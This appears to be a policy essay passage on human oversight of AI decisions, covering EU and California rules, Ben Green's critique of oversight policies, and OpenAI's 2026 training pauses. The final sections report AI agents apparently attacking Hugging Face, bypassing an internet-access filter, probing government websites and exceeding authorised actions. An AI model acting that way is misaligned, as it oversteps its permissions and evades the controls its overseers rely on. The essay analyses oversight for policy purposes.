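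But the rule has exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, that another law authorises, or to which the customer has explicitly agreed. Customers can still demand that a person review the decision if it was automated under the contract or consent exception. The online lender could then let its system judge every application and keep a few officers to handle complaints. If one applicant in fifty asked for a review, and each review cost $4, the rule would add 8 cents to the average cost of an application. Obeying it would hardly put a lender at a competitive disadvantage. The rule also does nothing about loans the system should have refused, because a fraudster whose loan is approved won't ask for a review.

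The EU's newer AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. The act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so supervision on the loop can be enough. Its credit category also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, which exempts one of the survey's two business examples.

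These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay partly supports Sotala and Yampolskiy's remark that legislation tends to lag behind technology. The European Commission had also argued that lighter rules would help European companies compete, so this may be a mild case of governments relaxing rules for fear of falling behind, though they have only postponed the duties.

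In 2026, California banned employers from firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar ban in October 2025, so business opposition delayed such a rule there too but did not prevent it. A ban of this kind is sensible for firing because the decision is rare and matters greatly to one person, and an employer loses little by waiting a day for a manager to make it. The worker also bears most of the harm from a wrong decision, so the employer has too little financial reason to pay for review.

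The effect of such a ban depends on what counts as a human decision. A manager who confirms fifty dismissals in ten minutes has kept the AI from deciding alone, but probably hasn't changed any of the outcomes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring a human can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed that agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. For example, a regulator could require the lender to test its officers with fake applications.

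### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, slowed down in the summer of 2026 after failures of its own systems. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that a large group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that month. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

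The second pause went further. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

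A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count against the claim that a company in a close race has to keep going. They fit the other half of Sotala's argument, in which established companies hold back because they have so much to lose from a malfunction. OpenAI paused without any assurance that its rivals would wait, and only months after Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. But the first pause was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. The second pause may set OpenAI back more, depending on how long it lasts.

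Because OpenAI develops AI as well as using it, most of what it gave up in the September pause was progress on new models. But the pause also covered "inference with tool-use", which means letting a finished model take actions. By stopping this, OpenAI withdrew permission to act, at least for the models and uses the pause covers. It could do so because it controlled the systems and could see what they had done. A lender that buys its AI from a supplier has fewer ways to discover such behaviour. If the supplier withdrew a model, the lender could rehire its loan officers or simply buy another company's system.
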